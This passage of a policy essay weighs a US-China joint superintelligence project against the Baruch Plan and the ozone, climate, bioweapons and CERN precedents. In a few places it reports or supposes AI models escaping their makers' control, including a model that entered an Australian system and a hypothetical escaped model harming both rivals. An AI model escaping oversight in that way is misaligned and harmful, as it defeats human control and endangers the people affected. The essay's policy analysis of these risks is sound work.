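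The critics also assume that enforcement is a bigger problem than research. If scientists don't know how to make superintelligence safe, inspectors can keep others from building it but can't supply that knowledge. That is a reason to fund shared safety research alongside the agency, and such research would not require a joint superintelligence project.

The American objection to global governance currently applies to an international agency too. Washington might accept direct inspections between two governments more readily than a new world body, and MIRI's draft agreement relies partly on such inspections. Neither government has publicly offered them.

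### Whether incidents have changed minds

Alarm about AI helped restart diplomacy between the U.S. and China. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had shown little interest in continuing Biden's talks. Officials attributed its reversal in May to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic. Bessent expected Google and OpenAI to make similar leaps. The two governments went from no official talks to agreeing on a warning channel in about four months.

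This is the best evidence against the premise that political will cannot appear in time. Mythos's capabilities frightened officials before any disaster had occurred. But Trump and Xi were also meeting to discuss trade, and both may have wanted something to announce, so the timing alone can't show how much of the agreement came from fear of AI.

Fear also strengthened the case for racing. In November Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Washington has responded to the same threat both by asking China for warnings and by trying harder to beat it. Trump's speech to the United Nations came after OpenAI's model had entered the Australian system, but the summer's incidents did not soften it.

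The events of 2026 caused limited harm, and a much worse incident might have a different effect. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green suggest that a devastating AI attack could persuade countries to give up some sovereignty. The response would probably depend on whose model caused the harm. If an American model escaped and damaged both the United States and China, each would have reason to restrain development. If a Chinese model damaged American hospitals, Congress might demand a faster American programme.

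Waiting for such a disaster is a poor strategy, since the first one might be too large to recover from. Andrea Miotti, who helped write the 2023 proposals for a joint consortium, makes this point in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) and wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another "warning shot".

### How quickly agreement could grow

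Analysts expect slow progress. Before the September talks, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge predicted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* that the two sides would try to agree on basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* forecasts a process of at least one to two years that would probably lead to technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures, beginning with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology, rather than a single treaty. Both countries first need institutions that can assess models and speak with authority, and responsibility for AI is currently scattered across many agencies.

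These are expert judgements without probabilities, and a shock could make them obsolete. But even the optimistic end of Asia Society's range is slow compared with some forecasts of AI progress. Hinton told American senators in September 2026 that Congress had about a year to act. If he is right, the two governments could still be negotiating how to report accidents when it is too late to agree on a moratorium. A joint project would take even longer, because they would also have to negotiate a charter, build the laboratory and find a way to stop everyone else from building superintelligence.

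## The attempt to put atomic energy under international control

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed banning countries from dangerous work on atomic energy and giving all such work to an international authority. This proposal is the closest precedent for a joint superintelligence project. The talks deadlocked within six months, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

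*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the idea of international control to scientists who worried about an arms race before the bomb existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling atomic energy. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime. After Hiroshima the idea quickly became respectable, and in December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

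### Why the planners gave up on inspection

To prepare the American position, the State Department appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official. The committee turned to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Their main expert was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), now better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, describes how the consultants first tried to design a system in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. They concluded unanimously that it would fail.

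Inspection looked difficult partly because peaceful and military atomic work are nearly the same until the last steps. A reactor that generates power can also produce plutonium for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what its owner intended. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank as well as read the meters. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were checking, since they couldn't search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and few good scientists would want to spend their careers on such policing.

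Barnard and colleagues thought rivalry was a bigger problem than any of these. As long as countries ran their own plants, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to start a secret programme of its own.

They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, operate every plant that could make material for bombs, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still use small research reactors, make radioactive materials for medicine and, later, generate some power under licence.

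Ownership would make inspection much simpler. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a breach, whatever its owner's purpose, and inspectors would not have to discover where ore mined for peaceful purposes was going. The Authority would also do its own research, which would attract better staff and help it recognise new ways of making a bomb.

The Authority could not defend its plants against the host country's army. Barnard and colleagues wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one country seized the ones on its territory, the others could seize the ones on theirs. The first country would still have to build a bomb, which would give the others time to respond.

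The plan relied on two technical claims. The first, which was sound, was that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so controlling uranium would mean controlling the bomb. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. The second was that engineers could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in other isotopes, leaving it useful for power but unusable in a bomb without a major effort to purify it. So many people questioned this second claim that within two weeks of the report's publication, the head of the wartime bomb project had called in a group of scientists to assess it, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe think the hope of denaturing fuel was misguided and that the planners could probably have known this at the time.

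### Who would take the first risk

Barnard and colleagues planned a staged transition. The United States would first share some theory, and the Authority would take control of raw materials. Plants and bombs would come later, on a schedule for governments to negotiate. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. If the plan collapsed during the transition, the Americans would still have bomb plants on their own soil. Barnard and colleagues saw this as a safeguard, but to the Soviet Union it meant years of exposure to a rival that still had its weapons.

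President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier popular with conservatives in Congress, to present the plan to the UN. Baruch changed it, partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposal. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto any penalty, and Baruch wanted to remove that veto for atomic violations. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which would leave too little time for a long debate.

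Baruch also weakened the Authority's monopoly on mining, to leave more to private industry, and made a survey of the world's uranium one of the Authority's first tasks. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the whole system, including the punishments, was working.

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union could bargain only with American ignorance of its atomic research and its uranium. Under the plan, it would have to reveal both at the start, after which the Americans could decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought that Baruch was wasting effort on the formal veto. They reasoned that the real penalty for a great power that broke the treaty would be war, which the other powers could wage whatever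 the Security Council's rules were.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. According to Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that month, countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. The Security Council veto would remain. In July, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko added that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace.

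Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building its own. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk, which is a simple case of the commitment problem.

### The votes and the end of the commission

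On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan. The vote was ten to nothing, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946). The report still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch declared his task fulfilled and resigned.

*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, follows the talks to their end. The Security Council sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947. The commission produced a second report that September and a third, admitting deadlock, in May 1948. The Americans then proposed suspending its work, and United Nations records show the Ukrainian delegate accusing them of trying to wreck the General Assembly's resolutions on atomic disarmament. The General Assembly insisted on more talks, which stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test. In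 January 1952 the Assembly replaced the commission with a new one on disarmament in general.

### Why the talks failed

Stalin may have been determined to have a bomb whatever the Americans offered. He committed the Soviet Union to building one after Hiroshima, opposed letting foreign inspectors in, and saw scientific exchange mainly as a way to get American secrets. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. However, nobody tested whether Stalin would accept a plan in which the United States gave up its bombs before the final stage.

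The American offer was half-hearted too. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, notes that officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the Authority or the stages. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades even without a deal. At least one historian thinks Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe find that Truman was interested at first but had given up by mid-1946, around the time Baruch presented the plan.

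Better terms on the veto and the order of steps would have removed the most obvious objections, but inspectors' access would still have been a problem. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed the locations of Soviet plants to American bombers. The Soviet Union had reason to fear an attack, because several American generals favoured striking before it had a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that it accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed.

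Meanwhile, the wartime alliance was breaking up. In February and March 1946, newspapers revealed a Soviet spy ring, and Soviet troops overstayed a deadline to leave Iran. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and was counting on the bomb to deter the much larger Soviet army in Europe, so giving up the bomb would have meant finding another defence.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, with more than enough causes to produce it. They doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan, and think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military strength or a more accommodating Soviet leader. This conclusion is persuasive, but it makes the case less useful as evidence for any one premise of the argument against a joint project, because one failure is not enough to tell whether distrust, secrecy, the quarrel over control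 or a determined rival would have been fatal alone. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome.

### Weak support and strong secrecy

Zaidi and Dafoe find it amazing that the plan got as far as it did. Proposals that would normally have seemed naive became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. But much of the support was weak, and some of it was cynical. Some officials backed negotiations because the public wanted them and because the Soviet Union would take the blame if the talks failed. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, set up Acheson's committee partly to keep Congress from taking over atomic diplomacy. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, changed his mind repeatedly about what to demand from Moscow and made his strongest appeal for cooperation just before he retired. Even Oppenheimer had lost hope by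 1947 and asked the new American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

Public opinion was just as unsteady. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought other countries would soon have it anyway. In October only 17% supported control through the Security Council, but 67% wanted the major powers to agree never to use the bomb. Support for international control fell sharply after the spy scandal.

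Secrecy made it harder for officials to judge what they would lose without a deal. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science advisers, had told Stimson in 1944 that other countries could catch up in about four. Groves won the argument because he controlled the secret information and could dismiss critics as ignorant of it. His estimate relied partly on a hidden American effort to buy up the world's best uranium, so few people could question it. Truman believed the American monopoly would last a long time, which made a deal seem less urgent, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

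Secrecy misled the American military as well. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had only about seven by the end of that year. In 1947 Truman was visibly shocked to learn how few there were.

### The limits that came later

After 1949 governments tried less ambitious measures. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but it doesn't own their mines or reactors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted the agency's inspections, while the five countries that had already tested bombs promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles and missile defences in 1972, and from 1987 they agreed to reduce their arsenals.

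These measures worked in part. Most countries that could build a bomb have not done so, which is a better result than Barnard and colleagues expected from inspecting nationally controlled plants. But inspectors missed a secret programme in Iraq that was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The 1972 limits did not stop the superpowers from putting more warheads on each missile, and the global stockpile of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. It has since fallen to around 12,000, but New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026.

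The superpowers could accept limits because they gave up much less than the Baruch Plan required. Each kept its own weapons and laboratories. By 1972 both could retaliate after any attack, so a few hidden missiles would not have won a war. Each could count the other's missile silos by satellite without permission, and neither had to accept regular inspections of its missile bases until the 1987 treaty. Their forces were also roughly equal, so they could trade missiles for missiles, whereas in 1946 the Soviet Union had only information to offer in exchange for bombs.

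The Non-Proliferation Treaty also had the advantage that both superpowers wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They could press their allies to join, and many of those allies relied on a superpower for protection. The United States and China might find it easier to stop third countries from building superintelligence than to share a laboratory with each other.

The first limits on superpower arsenals came 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, when each side had thousands of warheads. Governments could survive that delay because deterrence held. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics fear, an agreement reached only after both rivals have built it may be worthless.

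### How far the comparison holds

The table lists the differences that matter most for a joint project.

| | Atomic energy in 1946 | AI in late 2026 | Effect on a joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | One country has finished bombs | The US is months ahead; nobody is known to have superintelligence | Mostly easier |
| Who owns the technology | Governments | Mainly private companies | Harder |
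| What controllers must track | Uranium, with few other uses | Chips with many uses, and software | Harder |
| Evidence of danger | Two destroyed cities | Limited incidents and forecasts | Harder |
| Value of having more | Levels off once a state can retaliate | No obvious limit | Harder |
| Can it escape its makers? | No | Possibly | Harder to run safely, but easier to justify |

The United States would have less to surrender than in 1946, because no army depends on superintelligence as American planners depended on the bomb, and nobody would have to give up a finished weapon. Wallace's objection could still apply if China had to declare its data centres and smuggled chips while American companies kept their best models. But both countries have data centres, so they could open similar sites to each other at the same time, which was impossible when only one side had bombs. Washington could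 also repeat Groves's mistake by overestimating its lead.

In 1946 the US government already controlled the American atomic plants and could offer them to the Authority. Today's AI facilities are privately owned, so the government would first have to persuade or compel companies to give them up. Those companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI and have investors to repay. Zaidi and Dafoe expect companies to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. That may be too pessimistic, since governments can restrict chips and large training runs, but they would face much stronger commercial opposition than the Authority would have.

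Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent of uranium, and a joint project could borrow the Authority's best idea by being the only body allowed to run very large AI data centres. Any other such centre would then be a breach in itself, and inspectors would not need to know what it was computing. But businesses use the same chips for ordinary AI, so the ban would cost far more than a ban on private uranium mines. The amount of computing needed for a given capability also keeps falling, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is fairly stable. If developers eventually needed only common computers, governments would have to control something as widespread as clay or iron, a problem that Barnard and colleagues were glad to avoid.

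The strategic balance would also be weaker for AI than for atomic energy. A country that seized a finished AI model could run it immediately, whereas it would need months to make a bomb after seizing an atomic plant. The other members would have little time to respond, even if they held their own copies of the model.

The danger of the bomb was obvious in 1946, after the worst war in history, and governments still failed to agree on how to control it. This seriously weakens the argument that an AI disaster would produce a joint project. The comparison is not exact, because the Americans learned from Hiroshima that the bomb was a winning weapon as well as a terrible one, whereas the makers of an AI that harmed them would not learn that they had a winning weapon.

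Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other, and had less directly opposed interests, than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946. The United States has since restricted China's access to advanced chips and treated AI as a contest, so any advantage over 1946 is probably smaller now.

The planners of 1946 mainly had to settle who would control the atomic bomb, because a bomb has no aims of its own. A superintelligence might escape an international laboratory as easily as a national one. But a leader who believed that nobody could control a superintelligence would not have Stalin's reason for wanting a bomb, which he could reasonably expect to make his country more secure.

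## Comparison with ozone, climate, biological weapons and shared laboratories

The Baruch Plan was one attempt at global control, and governments have had very different results with other problems. They eradicated smallpox and phased out nearly all the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But greenhouse gas emissions have risen through three decades of climate treaties, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining a treaty that banned such weapons. Each case's implications for superintelligence depend on what the problem required of each country and how much a country could gain by cheating.

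### One good effort or everyone's restraint

A global public good is a benefit that nobody can withhold from any country, and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for others. Every country therefore has a reason to let others pay for it. The economist Scott Barrett, writing in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), distinguishes three ways in which countries' efforts can combine:

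- With a single best effort, only the largest contribution counts. One country that deflected an asteroid would save all the others.
- With a sum of efforts, the total counts. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from.
- With a weakest link, the smallest contribution counts. A disease that survives in one country can spread back to the rest.

If three countries contributed 9, 5 and 1 units, they would get 9 units of the good if it depended on the best effort, 15 if it depended on the sum of their efforts, and 1 if it depended on the weakest link.

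The fight against polio has involved both extremes. An American charity, the March of Dimes, paid for research on the two main vaccines, which the whole world could then use. But eradicating the virus requires every country to stop its spread. The eradication campaign began in 1988, missed its 2005 target and still hasn't finished.

A joint project has to learn how to build friendly AI and also prevent others from building unsafe AI. One good team could find the method for building friendly AI, much as one team can invent a vaccine. Preventing unsafe AI is more like eradicating a disease, because one careless developer could endanger everyone. The project's ban on rival projects can fail if just one capable country breaks it.

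Countries can succeed at a joint effort even when one country's failure would undo it. Smallpox killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in 1967, and the campaign that ended it needed only about $98 million in international aid. The benefits were about $1.35 billion a year, according to figures that Barrett cites. The United States gained $150 million a year, so it could have paid all the aid itself and recovered the money in eight months. Governments still gave little voluntarily, and the campaign nearly failed. It helped that each country's reason to cooperate grew as others succeeded, because the last country with smallpox could end the need for vaccination by eliminating the disease. Under a ban on superintelligence, the reason to cooperate may instead shrink as others comply, since the last country still trying to build it would have no competitors.

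In *Friendly AI as a global public good*, AI Impacts (2016) applies a later version of Barrett's scheme, assuming that governments lead the development of superintelligence. It classes the technical work of making AI safe as a single best effort, and expects that governments would seriously attempt it if they weren't racing. Refraining from seizing the benefits for one country belongs to another of Barrett's types, mutual restraint, which also covers the non-use of nuclear weapons. Restraint works like a weakest-link problem whenever a single breach can harm everybody, though the essay does not call it one.

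AI Impacts hopes that a shared understanding of the danger could create a taboo against building superintelligence like the one against using nuclear weapons, perhaps with a treaty among the states capable of building it. However, a country could build superintelligence in secret, whereas everyone would know if it used a nuclear weapon.

The essay also defines friendly AI as safe AI that serves humanity, which assumes that its owner will share it. The owner could withhold its medicines, profits and protection from anyone. Safety from a runaway AI is a public good, but countries can still fight over who controls a working one.

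### Why the ozone treaty worked

In the 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments began with the Vienna Convention of 1985, which set up cooperation on research, observation and scientific assessment (Connected to India, *WMO finds ozone layer remains on track to recovery*) but required no cuts in CFCs. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, members agreed to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1999, and they later tightened the limits.

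By November 2026 countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The UN's weather agency, the WMO, expects the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica, according to its *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

The CFC industry was small enough to regulate. A few companies dominated production, according to the International Science Council, and CFCs had fairly cheap substitutes, according to Anomaly's (2009) review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*. Only 46 countries ratified the Montreal Protocol at first, but they included all the major producers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

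Large countries also stood to gain from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that meeting the protocol's limits would cost the United States $21 billion. If the country acted alone, the benefits would be 65 times the cost, because American cuts would reduce the expected ozone loss in 2050 from 15.7% to 10.3%. If every country complied, the benefits would be 170 times the cost.

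Smaller countries had more reason to stay out, since others would protect the ozone layer for them. The protocol therefore restricted members' trade with outsiders in CFCs and products containing them. Suppose a country gains 3 by staying out and would lose 10 if all its trade in these goods stopped. If members account for 20% of that trade, the penalty is only 2 and the country stays out. Once they account for more than 30%, it does better by joining, and its joining raises the penalty for every country still outside. The protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so in this example it would have started well above the tipping point. Barrett describes this design as turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

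Poorer countries had other priorities and less to gain, partly because ozone loss is worst near the poles. In 1990, richer members agreed to pay the poorer countries' extra costs. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports $4.5 billion in grants to 144 countries by June 2026. In November, members agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027–2029.

Air samples can reveal cheating on the ozone treaty, but inspectors looking for secret AI training have no equivalent test. In 2018 scientists reported a rise in emissions of CFC-11, which countries were supposed to have stopped making by 2010. They traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. NRDC's *With CFC-11 Success Comes a Time to Reflect (Pt.II)* calls the response a major success if the fall lasts.

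The treaty also exempted chemicals that factories use to make other products, a loophole that took decades to matter. Negotiators allowed it because they thought that only 0.5% would escape and that production would decline, but Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that emissions were much higher. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), use of these chemicals rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, about 3.6% now escapes, and the ozone layer at middle latitudes could recover seven years late as a result. Governments still have time to close this loophole, but they might not have time to correct a similar mistake in an agreement on superintelligence.

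### Climate promises

Limiting climate change depends on countries' combined efforts, as protecting the ozone layer does, but it lacks most of ozone's advantages. Carbon dioxide comes from power stations, vehicles and factories in every country, and for decades the alternatives were expensive. *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta* (2022) models two kinds of harm that governments have little reason to count: harm to other countries and harm to future generations. Suppose a measure would bring the world benefits worth 100 in fifty years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, those benefits are worth about 23 today, and a country expecting 5% of them would value its share at about 1.1. It would refuse to pay 2 for the measure, although the world would gain far more than that.

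The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions limits for 38 rich countries. Anomaly notes that this gave more than 150 others a reason to free-ride. The United States never ratified it. Countries that missed their targets were supposed to punish themselves, and Barrett saw no way to make them do so. Governments failed to agree on a successor at every annual conference from 2009 to 2013, according to *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*.

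Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries must submit plans and report on them, but each chooses its own target. *Exploring Models for an International Legal Agreement on the Global Antimicrobial Commons* explains that the system relies on some countries taking the lead and trusting others to follow. *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, from Inside Climate News, describes a game in which Barrett and a colleague tested a similar arrangement. Players who could name and shame one another promised more, but most gave less than they had promised and barely more than players without that option.

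Fossil-fuel emissions reached about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, up from about 23 billion in 1990. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. The AI companies that promised safety thresholds in Seoul each set their own, as countries do with their emissions targets under the Paris Agreement.

Cheaper technology has probably helped climate efforts more than any penalty. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* reports that solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, and clean power can now be the cheaper choice. According to the essay, safe AI is unlikely to gain the same advantage over unsafe AI. If it did, even countries unconcerned about the danger would have a reason to choose it.

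### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The superpowers could accept such a weak agreement partly because they had nuclear weapons and doubted that biological ones would be much use in battle. The United States had already given up its own programme in 1969.

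The Soviet Union signed the ban and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with dozens of sites, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but some Western scientists believed the Soviet account. The West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the breach in 1992, 17 years after the ban took effect.

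If a state could hide so many people for so long, the small staff of a secret AI project might be easier to hide, although its data centres would not be. Members of the convention later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching determined cheats, and governments could make the same argument against inspecting AI laboratories.

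The world could survive the Soviet breach because biological weapons gave Moscow no decisive advantage over its rivals. Countries can also stockpile vaccines against a possible attack. Barrett expects governments to spend too little on preventing bioterrorism and more on limiting the damage to themselves, because most of the benefit of prevention goes to others and an attack could start in any country that failed to prevent it. Governments may be equally inclined to prepare defences against dangerous AI instead of preventing it, but no defence comparable to a vaccine exists against superintelligence.

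### Science that rivals can share

Governments can share a very expensive laboratory, as they do with CERN and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France. Barrett explains that sharing makes sense when a project costs more than any one country would gain from it, but less than all of them would gain together. Suppose a machine costs 10 and each of ten countries would gain 3 from it. A country that built it alone would lose 7, but if all ten split the cost equally, each would pay 1 and come out 2 ahead.

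The ITER fusion reactor began with Mikhail Gorbachev's proposal to Ronald Reagan at their 1985 summit. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006. The EU pays about 45% of the construction costs and the others about 9% each. A dispute over whether to build it in France or Japan delayed the project for about eighteen months, until Japan gave way in return for jobs and contracts. A 2024 schedule put the start of research in 2034, 49 years after Gorbachev's proposal. Bargaining over a superintelligence laboratory would be harder, and few governments expect to have that much time.

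Members of CERN and ITER can share the work because they give up little. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, so no member can use a discovery to dominate the others. Members also keep their own physics and fusion programmes, whereas a joint superintelligence project would require them to close competing AI projects. Politics can disrupt even harmless science. CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

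Developers of superintelligence also have less need to share costs than particle physicists do. CERN spends well over a billion Swiss francs a year, but Anthropic now spends several times that on computing and infrastructure in a quarter. Investors provide this money because they expect a profit, which they don't expect from particle physics research.

These laboratories are therefore a better precedent for shared safety research than for shared superintelligence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares such research to aviation safety, on which Boeing and Airbus cooperate even though they compete for customers. It recommends cooperation on some verification methods, risk management standards, and tests of dangerous capabilities, because these give little competitive advantage.

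### The cases compared

| Case | Capable parties | Gain from defecting | Visibility of defection | Who bears the harm | Can people correct mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | A few large producers at first | Small, given cheap substitutes | High, because the gases show up in the air | Everyone, especially near the poles | Yes, over decades |
| Climate | Nearly every country, though a few emit most | Moderate savings on energy | Fairly high | Everyone, especially later generations | Partly, and slowly |
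| Biological weapons | Many countries | Uncertain military value | Low | Victims, and possibly the attacker | Usually, but not the deaths |
| CERN and ITER | Dozens of countries | Very little | High, because others notice missing payments | Other members, through cost and delay | Yes |
| Superintelligence | Dozens of companies, mostly under two governments | Possibly world dominance | High for large data centres, low for what they compute | Rivals if control holds; everyone if it fails | Perhaps not |

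Work on superintelligence is hard to detect, like work on biological weapons, but the possible gain is much larger. It may also allow less time to recover from a mistake than any of the other cases. The main advantage for a joint project is that only a small number of governments would have to agree first.

### Does defection pay too much?

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that AI is harder to control than the climate because the benefit of defecting does not shrink over time. Overfishing eventually ruins the fishery, and pollution eventually harms the polluters, so in the long run each country does best if all of them cooperate. The first country to build AGI might instead keep extending its lead. The race may happen only once, and rivals may not see any damage until it is over.

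The essay supports this by ranking outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). In its long-run climate game, a country ranks mutual restraint at 4 and cheating alone at 3. In its AGI game, cheating alone ranks 4 and mutual restraint 3, so each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. But rankings don't show how much better one outcome is than another, and whether penalties can work depends on the size of that difference.

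In the ozone example, the gain from staying out was 3 and the loss from a full trade ban was 10, so the threat of a ban could keep a country in. If staying out were worth 12, no trade penalty would be enough, even with every other country in the agreement. The members would also have to make the outsider less likely to succeed, perhaps by denying it chips. If they cut its chance of success to 20%, its expected gain would fall to 2.4, and a trade penalty could work again. Denying chips could restrain most countries, but China makes some of its own and would be harder to stop.

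The essay is also too optimistic about climate. Warming does not make it profitable for one country to cut emissions alone, because most of the benefit still goes to others. A shared disaster changes incentives more reliably when countries know what would trigger it. Barrett (2013) found that treaties can easily keep countries below a known threshold for catastrophe if avoiding the catastrophe is worth far more than it costs. When countries are unsure where the threshold is, this cooperation normally collapses.

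The main reply to the essay's argument, which the essay acknowledges, is that disaster would strike the defector too. A country that burns coal bears only a small part of the harm, but one that lost control of a superintelligence could lose everything. If its leaders believed this, defecting would look much less attractive than the essay's ranking implies, and the race could become a trust game.

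However, nobody knows how capable an AI must be before it can escape control. Suppose the danger begins at one of the next 100 steps in development, each equally likely. If everyone knew it was step 50, they could all stop at step 49. If nobody knows, the first step carries only a 1% risk. A developer that gains 1 from each step and would lose 50 in a disaster expects to lose only 0.5 by taking it, so it goes ahead. The risk of each further step rises as the safe ones run out, but a developer who judged them one at a time would still take 50 steps, with an even chance of disaster along the way. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) similarly describes how rational players can cause a catastrophe that they all want to avoid and could prevent. Safety research that showed where the danger begins would therefore make an agreement easier to keep, even if it offered no way to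 make more powerful systems safe.

The small number of parties is a second reason to doubt that cooperating on AI is harder than cooperating on climate. In Barrett's example, the United States and Canada agree to clean up the Great Lakes, and each threatens to resume polluting if the other does. The threats are credible because resuming may then be the best response. When many countries cooperate, they lose more by carrying out such a threat, and most went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol after the United States refused to join. The United States and China could each credibly threaten to restart AI development, but this would deter cheating only if each could detect the other's cheating in time.

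An agreement among few parties also depends more on each one. Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the climate, as Anomaly points out, but an AI agreement would be of little use without both the United States and China. The number of capable parties will also grow as training gets cheaper, whereas a climate treaty already has to cover nearly every country.

Cooperation on AI is therefore harder than cooperation on climate mainly if leaders believe they could win the race and control the result. If they expect to lose control, they have less to gain from defecting than a country has from burning cheap coal.

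### Choosing fair precedents

Supporters of an AI agreement tend to cite the Montreal Protocol or CERN, while sceptics cite the Baruch Plan or Soviet anthrax. Either side can make its case look strong by choosing examples whose outcome it already knows. Barrett warns that the successes with smallpox and ozone are inspiring but not typical. Barrett lists finished eradication campaigns against five human diseases. Only the smallpox campaign succeeded, while those against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria failed.

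Ozone depletion was also an unusually easy problem to cooperate on. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that the public could easily understand the risk of skin cancer, scientists agreed on the cause, industry had substitutes, and most countries expected to gain more than they paid. A government considering a ban on superintelligence has none of these advantages to the same degree.

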